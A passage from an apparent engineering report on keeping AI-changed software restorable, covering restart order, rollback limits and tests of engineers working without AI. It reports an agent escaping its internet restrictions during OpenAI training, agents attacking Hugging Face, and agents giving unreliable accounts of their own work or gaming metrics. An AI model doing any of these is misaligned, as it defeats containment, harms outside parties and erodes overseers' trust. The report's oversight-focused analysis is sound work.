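Restarting software can cause a surge in demand, much like the refrigerators that all switch on at once. The search service normally answers 90% of searches from a *cache*, a store of recent answers, and passes the rest to the database. At 1,000 searches a second, the database receives 100. After a restart the cache is empty, so the database would receive all 1,000. If it can handle only 300, it would fail again within moments of the website opening. The engineers should therefore admit a quarter of the customers at first, or 250 searches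 a second, and more as the cache fills. When the cache can answer half of all searches, they can admit 60% of customers, which would send the database 300 searches a second.

The company could use this order.

| Stage | What the engineers do | What they check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch off the agent, close the website and stop all scheduled jobs | No agent sessions and no customer traffic |
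| 2 | Start network addressing, clocks and the login service, using the emergency account and the printed plan | An engineer can log in normally |
| 3 | Restore the main database so that programs can read it but not change it | Last reservation matches the separate log, or the gap is known |
| 4 | Allow changes, then start reservations, pricing and payments | A test booking has the right price and one payment |
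| 5 | Remove outdated messages from the queue and start confirmations | One test customer receives one email |
| 6 | Start search and admit 25% of customers, then more in steps | Database stays below 300 searches a second for 15 minutes |
| 7 | Start the remaining services and scheduled jobs | Each passes its own test |
| 8 | Let the agent read the system, but not change it | Somebody has found the cause and reviewed the agent's access |

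Stage 5 comes before the customers because the queue may still hold Tuesday's messages. If the engineers started the confirmation service without checking the queue, it might email people about bookings that no longer exist.

With three engineers, the company can also build islands. One engineer could prepare the payment service while another prepares reservations. Before connecting the two services, they should compare the records, because a customer may have paid in the last minute before the shutdown without getting a room. Otherwise, an automatic job might refund the payment while an engineer is restoring the booking.

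The restart needs a second way to begin, because if the emergency account fails at stage 2, no later stage can run, just as Portugal had to wait for its first generator. A second security key, kept at another site and tested separately, would be a cheap precaution. The engineers should also try stage 2 on a copy that is completely cut off from the live system. If the copy uses the live login service without anyone noticing, it will start in a rehearsal but fail in a real shutdown, when that service is down too.

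By stage 7 the order no longer matters much, and the engineers can start whichever service customers miss most. Before then, one new dependency can make the whole plan useless. If the agent changes the login service to read its settings from the main database, stage 2 will need something that starts only at stage 3. Both services would keep working, and nobody would notice the problem until the next shutdown. The company should therefore adopt the stricter half of NERC's rule on updates. A fixed script can check each proposed change against the restart order and block any that makes an early stage depend on a later one until an engineer has revised and tested the plan.

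## When AI-written code and infrastructure become too complex to restore

Every change an agent makes can pass its checks and still, together, the changes can leave a system that its engineers cannot restore. At 120 changes a day, the booking company's agent makes about 22,000 in six months. By then it may have rewritten most of the 40 services, and the earlier versions may no longer start.

A system can be "too complex to restore" in two ways. The new version may be too large or obscure for anyone to repair, or the old version may have become unusable. Engineers can deal with the first problem by rolling back, but only if the old version is still usable.

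### How much code AI writes, and how much people read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into the main version of its software in May 2026. Anthropic sells Claude and calculated the figure itself. The figure also covers only who wrote the code, and engineers could in principle have read all of it.

Nobody could have read the new version of Bun as fast as Claude produced it. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Sumner, then moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, and disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel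 and rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. None of the new code compiled at first, and Claude spent roughly another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The port took 11 days in all.

An engineer reading 300 lines an hour, an assumed pace, would need about 1,785 hours, or almost 45 working weeks, to read 535,496 lines. The change that brought the port into Bun added more than a million lines, so reading all of it would take nearly twice as long. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems and correcting their process. His confidence in the code came from adversarial reviews and a test suite with a million assertions, or individual checks, that works whatever language Bun is written in.

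A port suits this approach well because the old code shows what the new code should do, and the same tests apply to both. When an agent invents a new pricing service, engineers have no old code to compare it with and no existing tests to run.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting them). By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5 times.

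The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If both comparisons start from the same period, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The results for quality were better than those numbers might suggest. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on incidents or maintainability. A count of reversals also doesn't show how long each one took, or how often someone wanted to reverse a change but found it no longer practical.

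### Unread changes and missing reasons

Unread code mainly prevents repair, not rollback, because engineers can reinstall an earlier version without understanding the new one. But if many changes have followed that version, reinstalling it can also undo work they need. In *AI Agents Will Break Your Rollback Strategy*, Thakur describes a team that rolls back to fix one fault and may also remove a security patch, a customer's database migration and another team's urgent fix. Thakur founded a company that works on this problem and gives no data on how often it happens, but Waghmare and Sufi found the same loss of later work in their file tests.

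Thakur's remedy is to isolate the failing part first, for instance by switching off one feature. The team then undoes one small component or releases a correction. It seldom returns the whole system to an earlier state. Switching off a feature is a good first step for people too, if each feature has its own switch. But he relies on automatic tools to find which of many overlapping changes caused the fault. If those tools use AI, engineers may not have them when they need to undo an AI's work, and would then be better off with fewer changes to search through.

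If an agent doesn't record the reasons for its changes, problems can appear much later. Suppose it adds a two-second pause to the payment service because the bank rejects requests that arrive too close together, but doesn't record why. An engineer later investigating slow payments thinks the pause is pointless and removes it, and payments begin to fail. She could cause the same failure by rolling the service back to a version from before the pause. Engineers can still roll back without knowing the reasons for past changes, but they may bring back an old fault that nobody remembers.

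People leave out reasons as well. They can often be asked later, though, and they tend to remember a bad afternoon with the bank.

### Services that rely on each other's accidents

A program can come to depend on another program's undocumented behavior. Suppose version 30 of the pricing service lists a hotel's rooms in no particular order, while the agent's version 31 happens to list the cheapest first. A week later, the agent rewrites the search page to advertise the first room on the list as the cheapest. When version 31 turns out to miscalculate a tax, the engineers reinstall version 30. This corrects the tax, but the search page now advertises whichever room is listed first as the cheapest, even when it isn't.

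A record of dependencies would show that the search page uses the pricing service, but probably not that the page relies on the order of the list. The engineers can avoid the problem by restoring both services to the same baseline, because those versions have already worked together. Hidden dependencies like this are therefore more of a problem when rolling back one service than when restoring the whole system.

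*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that AI-written code can look neatly divided into separate parts while introducing hidden dependencies between them. It also cites research on projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, where code complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30%. Both results suggest that it is harder to change one part of such systems alone, though neither measures rollback.

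Many companies describe their servers, networks and permissions in files, and a program such as Terraform builds the real ones to match. If somebody changes a live server directly, the files no longer describe it. Engineers call this *drift*. Suppose the agent ends an outage by opening a network connection between the payment service and the bank, but doesn't add the connection to the files. If engineers later rebuild the network from the files, payments will stop even if they restore everything the files describe, because the connection was never recorded.

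### Data and programs that go out of date

The staged price change showed how one new data format can stop an old program from reading current records. Rollback gets harder as formats accumulate. If the agent changes the reservation format every week, then after 12 weeks the engineers need either 12 conversion scripts, run in reverse order, or one script that converts directly to the baseline format. The set of 12 is of little use if any script is missing.

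Some conversions lose information permanently. If the agent combines the first-name and family-name fields, no script can reliably split "Maria del Carmen Ruiz Soto" into the original two fields. The engineers can still run the baseline with its old data, but they then lose 12 weeks of bookings. New formats hinder repair much less, since engineers who understand the current program can fix it in place.

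Old programs also stop working without anyone changing them. To *build* a program, or turn its source code into something a computer can run, engineers need the right compiler and the right versions of other people's libraries, and a publisher may have withdrawn one of those libraries. Keeping the finished program as well as its source avoids that problem, but the program may need an operating system that the hosting company has retired or a certificate that has expired. A hotel chain may have closed the connection that the old version used to check for free rooms.

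Sometimes all the files are still there, but nobody remembers how to run them. For example, an old reservation service might start only if its message queue is empty, and the one engineer who knew this might have left. It is easier to write the instructions while the service is in use than to reconstruct them a year later.

Bun's users still had an old version to return to on 19 July (Willison, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust port since 17 June, but the latest numbered release of Bun on GitHub was still v1.3.14, from 12 May. A team that distrusted the port could stay on that release without reading any Rust. The longer it stays, the more fixes it will miss, because developers will presumably make most new ones only in Rust.

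The five mechanisms affect repair and rollback differently.

| Mechanism | Repairing the new version | Rolling back one service | Restoring the whole baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| More changes than people can read | Slow or impossible | Works if engineers can find the change | Works, but removes more later work |
| Reasons never recorded | Slow and risky | Works, but may revive an old fault | Same |
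| Reliance on undocumented behaviour | Slow and risky | Often breaks other services | Works if the baseline is complete |
| New data formats | Little affected | Fails without a conversion script | Works with old data, but newer data needs conversion |
| Old version no longer builds or runs | Little affected | Fails | Fails |

These effects follow from how software works, and the table has no failure rates because none of the studies in this section measured them.

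### When every saved version has the same fault

With a good baseline, a company can run software that nobody understands and still recover from faults introduced after the baseline was saved. Rollback does not help with a fault that every saved version contains. The defect behind the Exchange Online outage was about four months old, and a security hole in a common library may be older than all the company's backups. The fault can also come from outside, as when a bank changes the format of its payment requests and every version of the payment service stops working at once.

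In those cases somebody has to change the code. If the agent is unavailable or distrusted, an engineer has to do it alone, in a program she may never have read. Each new baseline also contains more of the agent's code than the last, so after a year the engineers might be able to restore a baseline and still be unable to change it safely.

So even if the agent's rollbacks are excellent, the company still needs people who understand AI-written code well enough to make small corrections to it. Three recent studies bear on whether people can do this.

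### Can people still maintain AI-written code?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a Java recipe website, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Almost all participants across the two phases were professional developers.

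The 40 people who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who received unassisted code took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase. They kept the website small so that newcomers could learn it quickly, and collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before autonomous coding agents were common. The developers in the first phase mostly steered their assistants closely, whereas the booking company's agent works across 40 services with three engineers watching.

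Size may be the bigger difference. One AI-assisted participant in the first phase added 10,788 lines, while no one working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of those 10,788 lines were comments, tests and a styling library, so they were less daunting than the total suggests. Borg and colleagues still warn that code that is easy to generate could bloat programs until their volume makes them hard to maintain, even if each file is easy to read.

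The participants also faced no emergency. Nearly half of those in the two phases took breaks or worked in several sittings, and one person in the second phase spent about 13 hours on the task after studying for even longer. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to that phase submitted a working solution. Many of the others were probably busy volunteers, but a company would have to count an engineer who gives up as a failure.

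Sawada and colleagues tracked later changes to 508 files created by agents in 100 popular open-source projects and to 508 files created by people in the same projects. Human accounts made 83.21% of the 1,543 commits to the agents' files, so at first sight people do most of the maintenance of AI-written code.

But the researchers identified AI commits by account name. If a developer asks a coding assistant for a correction and commits it under her own name, the commit counts as human. The true human share could therefore be much lower, and the study cannot show how many of those people could have done the work unaided.

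Files written by agents received about half as many commits in the first month as files written by people, and a smaller share of those commits were bug fixes. The code may have been good, but Sawada and colleagues also suggest more worrying explanations, such as that developers avoid files they find hard to understand or that some of the files are hardly used. A company that finds rarely changed code in its own system should ask which explanation applies.

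The third study, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), is a published plan for measuring technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. It has no results yet. The researchers will restore old open-source projects to their state just before a developer fixed a problem, ask AI agents to fix it, and compare the agents' code with the developer's. They will then estimate how the differences would add up over successive releases. They hypothesize that agents will accumulate debt faster, but the paper can't yet be cited as evidence of this.

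No participant in these studies had to restore an earlier version or meet a deadline like the one an outage would impose. *Echoes of AI* comes closest, but it supports only the claim that a competent developer can often extend a small AI-assisted program in an afternoon without AI. A company would have to run a trial on its own system to learn whether its night shift could restore or correct a large program before serious harm occurred.

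### Keeping a version that people can restore

The mechanisms suggest five controls. Companies already use one of them, keeping old versions. For example, administrators used snapshots to recover virtual servers after the CrowdStrike failure. The other four controls and all the numbers below are proposals.

**A maintained baseline.** Each baseline should include the source code, the compiled programs, the libraries, the compiler, the start-up instructions and a script that converts current data to the baseline's format. Engineers should start every stored baseline once a week, because certificates expire and connections to outside services stop working. The company could keep the newest baseline and one from each of the past six months. If starting and checking one takes 45 minutes, all seven take an engineer just over five hours a week.

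Tests that don't depend on a program's internals are especially useful here. Bun's test suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Similarly, a test that books a room and compares the price with a known answer can check any baseline, including one whose code nobody on the shift has read.

**A cap on changes since the last baseline.** Undoing changes one at a time within four hours limited the agent to 16 of them. If the engineers restore the whole baseline instead, the limit depends on how many of the lost changes they must put back at once, such as security patches or a new tax rate. The largest number of changes is

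*N* = *p* × *t* ÷ (*m* × *q*)

where *p* is the number of engineers, *t* the minutes left after everything else, *m* the minutes needed to put one change back and *q* the share of changes that cannot wait.

Suppose the fault has the eight-hour limit. The estimated restoration time is doubled as a margin, so the estimate can be at most 240 minutes. Diagnosis and the other fixed steps take 65 minutes, copying and restarting the services takes 90, and a script needs 25 to put back recent reservations. That leaves 60 minutes. If each essential change takes 15 minutes, three engineers can handle 12 of them in that time. If 1 change in 20 is essential, the cap is 240 changes in total. The agent makes that many in two days and would then have to wait for a new baseline. For faults with a one-hour limit, a full restoration is too slow however low the cap on changes is.

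A cap on only the number of changes is easy to evade. The Bun port, for example, arrived as a single pull request with more than a million added lines. The cap also needs to limit the number of lines changed. Otherwise, a company might reward its agent for making fewer, larger changes, whose parts are harder to undo separately.

**Required explanations.** For each change, the agent would write down why it made it, what the new code relies on and what might now rely on the new code. In the payment example, one sentence about the bank would have been enough. Agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable, so engineers should check a sample. At five minutes each, checking all 120 of a day's explanations would take ten hours, but checking a random dozen would take one. For some of the sampled changes, the engineer should check the explanation against the code, not just review how it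 is written.

**Standard components.** The agent should use widely known databases, queues and libraries, and write its own only if an engineer agrees. Engineers can then consult a public manual during an outage, and the company can hire people who already know the components. Borg and colleagues speculate that AI assistants already push code towards familiar patterns, which would help, but their experiment did not test this. Standard components may be slower or fit the job less well than custom ones.

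For a few services, such as login and payments, the company should also keep the code short enough for people to read. At 300 lines an hour, an engineer can read 12,000 lines in a 40-hour week. If those services stay below that size, an engineer can know them well enough to fix a fault present in every baseline. The company can accept code that is harder to understand in a service that recommends hotels, because it can switch that service off.

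A system gradually becomes hard to restore, though each change the agent makes looks harmless. Fixed numerical thresholds for warning signs make it easier to stop in time.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changes since engineers last restored and ran a baseline | 240 | The agent waits |
| Stored baselines that no longer start | 1 of 7 | Engineers repair or replace it within a week |
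| New data formats with no tested way back | 1 | Block the change |
| Changes this month that no person has read | One third | Halve the agent's daily limit |
| Services that a randomly chosen engineer cannot explain in ten minutes | 4 of 40 | No new features in those services until somebody can |

The one-third figure is close to the share that went without human review by the end of the study by He and colleagues. They found no sudden drop in quality at that level, so reaching one-third is a reason to look more closely, not proof of danger. The fifth test also depends on staff keeping up their skills, since an engineer who has stopped reading code will fail it for almost any service.

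Fixed scripts and engineers should do the counting, because an agent that can edit the records can also make the numbers look better. The company will lose some work because of the thresholds. If a baseline fails to start on a Friday evening and nobody repairs it until Monday, the agent may be idle for most of the weekend. The head of operations will then be tempted to raise the cap to 500. Before she does, she should time the engineers on a restoration with 500 changes to sort through.

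## Testing whether people can carry out the rollback without AI

The cap of 240 changes depends on guesses, such as 90 minutes to copy and restart the services and 15 minutes to reverse one change. The company can replace these guesses with measurements only by having its engineers carry out rollbacks while the AI is off. AWS warns that a rollback written six months ago and never run may not work. But AWS is discussing the automated rollback of an agent's own settings there, and does not call for testing people working without AI.

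### A test procedure

The booking company could run each test as follows.

1. Write down the time limit, the pass criteria and any exclusions before choosing a change.
2. Draw a change at random from the log of what the agent did in the past month.
3. Use the three engineers on duty, without warning them, while colleagues cover the live services. Nobody who wrote or reviewed the rollback plan may take part or answer questions.
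4. Set up a copy of the system as it stood before the change, apply the change, and add later work, such as 40 new bookings and a few corrections by staff.
5. Remove every AI tool, and try each one to confirm that it no longer works.
6. Inject a fault and send the engineers an alert or a customer complaint. Don't tell them which change is responsible, and include at least one misleading alarm.
7. Have an observer write down when each step ends, from noticing to verifying, without helping.
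8. Have someone outside the team compare the result with the expected state and look for every piece of later work.
9. Record the result, even if the engineers gave up, and give each problem to a named person to fix.

The company draws changes for testing after the agent has made them, so the agent cannot write better plans only for the changes that engineers will test. But a plain random draw would often miss the most dangerous changes. If 2% of changes affect payments, ten draws would include none of them about 82% of the time. The company should also draw separately from each important type of change.

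Most changes in the log will be sound, so the tester has to inject a fault. If the draw picks a new version of the pricing service, she could make that version apply the wrong tax rate. The fault should be one the change could plausibly have caused, or the engineers will be looking for something that would never happen.

Removing the AI takes more work than switching off the agent. The engineers' code editor may suggest the next command, their search engine may put an AI summary above the results, and their monitoring program may use a model to group alerts and name a likely cause. Their phones contain assistants, and the company chat, the ticket system and a supplier's help line may too. Blocking connections to these tools is safer than asking people not to use them. Engineers can work from saved manuals instead of web search. If the login service stops working because it sends each login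 to an AI fraud check, the test has revealed a dependency missing from the plan.

Monitoring deserves particular care because staff have good reason to leave it to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, compared with 25% for writing code that serves its models. An engineer who no longer monitors the system may still be able to run a restore script, but she may take much longer to realize she needs to.

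### Four levels of test

A full test takes up most of a shift, and simpler tests can find many of the same problems sooner. The company can choose among four levels of testing.

| Level | What a success shows | What it can miss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | A stranger understands the steps, and the named files and accounts exist | Whether the commands work, and how long they take | None |
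| Discussion exercise | The engineers agree on who decides, whom to call and what comes first | Steps that people can describe but not carry out | Very little |
| Copy of the system | The commands work, later work survives, and the team finishes in a measured time | Any difference between the copy and the live system | Small, if the copy is isolated |
| Live system | The rollback works with real accounts, data and traffic | Faults and conditions that nobody tried | An outage, lost bookings or lost sales |

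The levels of testing that require less effort should come first. An engineer who reads the plan can discover in five minutes that it names a server the company has retired, and errors like this should be found before a live test.

In a discussion exercise, someone describes an incident step by step and the engineers say what they would do. This can miss problems because people describe the official procedure without having to carry it out. Google once tested whether a data centre could run on backup generators for a long time without its usual managers. The staff needed a six-figure sum for diesel fuel, and the planners expected them to use a documented emergency spending process. Nobody at the site knew where to find the process, and an employee offered to put the fuel on his own credit card. In a discussion, somebody would probably have said "we use the emergency process", and the problem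 would have gone unnoticed.

People can fail safely on a copy of the system, as pilots could when they attempted United 232's landing in a simulator. But a copy of a software system has its own hazards. For example, if it keeps the live email settings, it could send cancellation notices to real customers.

Only a live test includes everything the rollback depends on. The booking company could begin at a quiet hour with the support-ticket service, which only staff use. The agent is still available during a test, so the company can switch it back on if customers are about to suffer, but it should then count the test as a failure.

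### Google's disaster recovery tests

Google's engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006 to run live tests that deliberately cause failures in important systems and business processes, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes it as an annual exercise lasting several days. The organisers exclude critical staff, experts and leaders, much as a test of unaided rollback excludes the AI.

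One of the first scenarios, in 2007, was a zombie invasion of a data centre. Krishnan, a programme manager at Google, said in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) that zombies go after people, so the exercise was more about staff than machines.

Google's first tests were safe and caused no disruption, but some were not very useful. It later simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View by shutting down a data centre. Some teams kept their services running by moving them to their own workstations. But a real earthquake would have hit the offices too, so the testers also disconnected the campus, and those services failed. The loss of the data centre had also disrupted the authentication systems in ways many people had not expected, locking most teams out of their workstations.

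A tester at the booking company should block workarounds in the same way. An engineer who loses access to the company's assistant may turn to a chatbot on her phone, which would not work in an emergency that also cut off the internet.

The tests also exposed problems one after another. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could take only 40 callers. One caller then put the line on hold, which played hold music to everyone on the call. If Google had stopped testing after fixing the first problem, more people would have known about the plan, but it still would not have worked.

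The exercises occupy hundreds of staff for several days, and have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. To limit the damage, experts from several teams review each test, every test has a plan for reverting it, and a command centre monitors them all. Google also runs risky new tests in a sandbox first, although Krishnan warns that a sandbox may be configured very differently from the live system.

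She writes as an insider, and her account predates AI agents. It describes the faults that Google found but gives no figures on whether real recoveries became faster. It is still good evidence that live tests find dependencies that careful engineers overlook, and that documents alone don't show what staff will do.

### Pass criteria and the number of trials

A trial should pass only if the engineers finish in time, the services match the expected state, all the later work is still there, and nobody used an AI model or got help from anyone off duty. If the repair loses even one customer's booking, the trial fails, even if the rest of the repair is excellent.

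The company can require the engineers to finish within half the time limit to pass, which keeps the doubled margin from its time calculation. It could justify a smaller margin for a test at 3 a.m. with misleading alarms, because that test already includes some of the problems the margin is meant to cover.

The company also needs to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Otherwise someone will discard a bad result by blaming something like a slow network. Google lets a service skip a test that its team already knows it would fail, but counts the skip as a failure. No service can skip a test because its team claims it would pass. The booking company could adopt both rules.

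Even a fair trial proves little by itself. If a rollback really works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Ten successes in ten trials cannot rule out a success rate as low as 74%, though the true rate may be much higher. If the ten changes were chosen at random from the month's 3,600, more than 900 of the others could still be impossible to undo.

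The company's rule requires one successful rehearsal of each type in the past 90 days. This will catch a rollback that never works, but one that works half the time has a 50% chance of passing.

Requiring 29 successes out of 29 has the opposite problem, because a rollback with a true success rate of 95% would fail this test about three times in four. The company can allow one failure if it plans for more trials, and would then need 45 successes out of 46 for the same 90% bound. It has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because if it restarts the count after every failure, even a poor rollback will eventually have a long enough run of successes to pass.

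Running 29 trials of 85 minutes each with three engineers also takes 123 hours of work. The company might run all 29 for permissions and payments, but only ten elsewhere, using the measured times there for extra information. Ten trials that all end near 70 minutes are better evidence for a 120-minute target than ten that end at 119, although both sets give the same lower bound.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials by one team aren't, because the engineers remember the answer from last time and bring the same knowledge to every trial. Suppose half of a company's teams always succeed and half always fail. If the company tests one of the successful teams 29 times, the formula gives a success rate of at least 90%, but the team on a randomly chosen shift would succeed only half the time.

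A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of trials per team and *r* measures how alike one team's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, 30 trials by one team are worth about two independent ones, which lowers the bound to roughly 22%. Three trials by each of ten teams are worth 15, for a bound of 82%.

The booking company has only 12 engineers, enough for four teams that share no members. It can't form ten such teams, but it can test all 12 people in varying combinations. The remaining uncertainty would then be mostly about changes, faults and conditions that nobody has tried. Running the same fault on the same copy 29 times would barely reduce it.

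### A rollback that works but takes too long

Suppose the random draw picks the agent's rewrite of 600 permissions, which the engineers can undo with the saved list and the fixed script. The limit is 240 minutes, so the test target is 120.

| Step | Estimate (min) | Measured (min) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 | 12 | The engineers took the first complaint for a forgotten password |
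| Diagnosing | 25 | 118 | They followed a false alarm, then read through the day's changes |
| Deciding | 5 | 21 | They tried to reach the head of operations for approval |
| Gathering people and access | 15 | 38 | The only security key was in a locked safe |
| Executing | 20 | 23 | The script ran normally |
| Verifying | 15 | 41 | They looked into nine entries that the script had skipped |
| **Total** | **85** | **253** | |

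The restored state was correct. The script put back 591 old values and left alone nine permissions that staff had properly changed since, so no later work was lost. But the rollback took 13 minutes longer than the limit and more than twice the target time.

A faster script would barely help, because the total would still be 230 minutes even if the script finished instantly. Splitting the change into smaller batches would not save much time either, because the longest step was finding the cause, which took 118 minutes.

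Diagnosis took so long because the engineers normally rely on an AI feature in the monitoring program to connect an alert with a recent change. The company can replace that feature with a fixed script that lists every change to the affected service, newest first. The engineers waited for approval they did not need, so the company should write in the first line of the plan that any of them can order the rollback. A second key would shorten the wait for access. The restore script should print who changed each skipped entry, and when. The company can also send an alert when several people lose access within a few minutes.

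With these improvements, the company might expect 5 minutes for noticing, 30 for diagnosing, 5 for deciding, 15 for access, 23 for the script and 20 for verifying. The total of 98 minutes would meet the target, but it is another estimate. The company has to test it with different engineers and another permissions change, because the first team now knows the answer. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* applies the same principle to updates that agents propose for themselves, requiring fresh samples to test any candidate that was improved using earlier test results.

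The company's rule bars the agent from making more changes of this type until a new test succeeds. The engineers should also check which earlier permissions changes are still in place, because the company approved the rollbacks for those changes based on the same wrong estimate.

### Finding people to work without AI

Tests like these need people willing to work without AI, who are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, had this problem in a study that began in August 2025 and measured how much AI speeds up programmers. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

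A growing share of the developers approached for the study did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

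METR had cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which complicates the finding. METR thinks the main reason for it was the developers' higher expectations of AI, but accepts that the lower pay probably contributed.

The study measured people's willingness to work without AI, and it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to. It matters for rollback tests mainly because choice can skew which engineers and changes get tested. If the booking company asks for volunteers, it will probably get the engineers who are most comfortable without AI. If the volunteers can also choose the changes, they will tend to leave out those where AI helps most. Both effects would make the results look too good, so the company has a strong reason to assign the staff and draw the changes at random.

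An employer can run the test during paid working hours, which METR could not do with independent developers. It should record refusals. If four of 12 engineers decline and the other eight pass, the company has evidence only about those eight, and the other four will still work some night shifts. Half-hearted attempts are harder to interpret than refusals, since people may work more slowly in an exercise than when customers are losing money. METR's ideas for better studies include shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks, and a company could use all three.

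Some workplaces may have almost nobody left who is used to working without AI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI, the median researcher in a survey there would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or alternatively 40% of its staff, to keep such agents for three months. The question was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but their answers still suggest that staff would resist a long test without AI.

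### When companies really lose their AI

Companies sometimes lose their AI outside a planned test. In September 2026, OpenAI withdrew some of its own models after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. The company decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

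OpenAI's 11-day pause in training does not show that staff can manage without AI. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause also applied only to the most capable models, and the three news reports describe the security work but not how researchers did their other work.

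An earlier withdrawal, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, mostly delayed work. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later opened a more limited route for running code and cleared jobs one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A significant number of jobs were still on hold in mid-August, and the stricter security requirements had caused substantial costs and delays. Research can often wait for weeks, but a company can't leave wrong prices on its website that long.

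On 25 September 2026, a Friday afternoon in California, an unplanned outage took Codex down for 68 minutes. *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a developer who had four long tasks stuck on "reconnecting" and went to the gym. Another user, who had been using Codex to free up disk space, saw a screen full of login errors and feared he had deleted something he needed. Others changed their settings and installed updates before they learned that the service was down. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a test should also require engineers to work out for themselves whether the failure is in the AI, their own system, or both.

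An outage at the agent's provider is also a good time for a small test, because it removes the AI without warning. The head of operations could keep the name of a randomly drawn change in a sealed envelope. If the live services are healthy during the outage, the engineers on duty would open the envelope and undo that change on the spare copy. They would also record which of their other tasks stopped, which they continued by hand, and how long the manual work took.

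### How a test can mislead

Engineers who know the test date will read the plan, fetch the key and check their passwords beforehand, which improves the test result without making the rollback itself any better. If the team in the permissions test had got access in the expected 15 minutes instead of 38, it would have finished in 230 minutes and met the four-hour limit. The engineers taking the test don't need to know about it in advance, though managers and the colleagues covering the live services do.

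If one engineer finds the cause, runs the script and checks the result while two others watch, the company has tested only that engineer, and the others may be unable to do the rollback without her. The observer should record who did each step, and the company should repeat the test on a day when that engineer is off duty.

AI use during the test is easy to overlook because it is habitual. An engineer may accept a suggestion from her editor without noticing that a model produced it. The tester should check the network logs afterwards for connections to AI services. She should also ask the engineers what help they missed having, since someone who says that diagnosis felt the same as usual may still have had a working assistant. Engineers may use notes that an AI wrote before the test only if they could also reach those notes in a real emergency.

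Copies become outdated as the agent changes the live system. A rollback that succeeds on a copy from March may fail in June if three services have come to depend on a table that did not exist in March. Restores also take less time on a smaller copy, so a restore that takes 2 minutes on a copy with 50,000 reservations could take 200 minutes on a live database with 5 million. Before each test, a fixed script should compare the service versions, permissions and row counts for each table in the copy and the live system, and the tester should postpone the test if they differ too much.

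## Practising often enough to keep the skill

Suppose three of the booking company's engineers pass the permissions test on 1 March. By September, one may have left, the agent may have rewritten the login service, and the other two may not have traced a fault without AI since the spring. The company therefore has to decide how long a pass stays valid.

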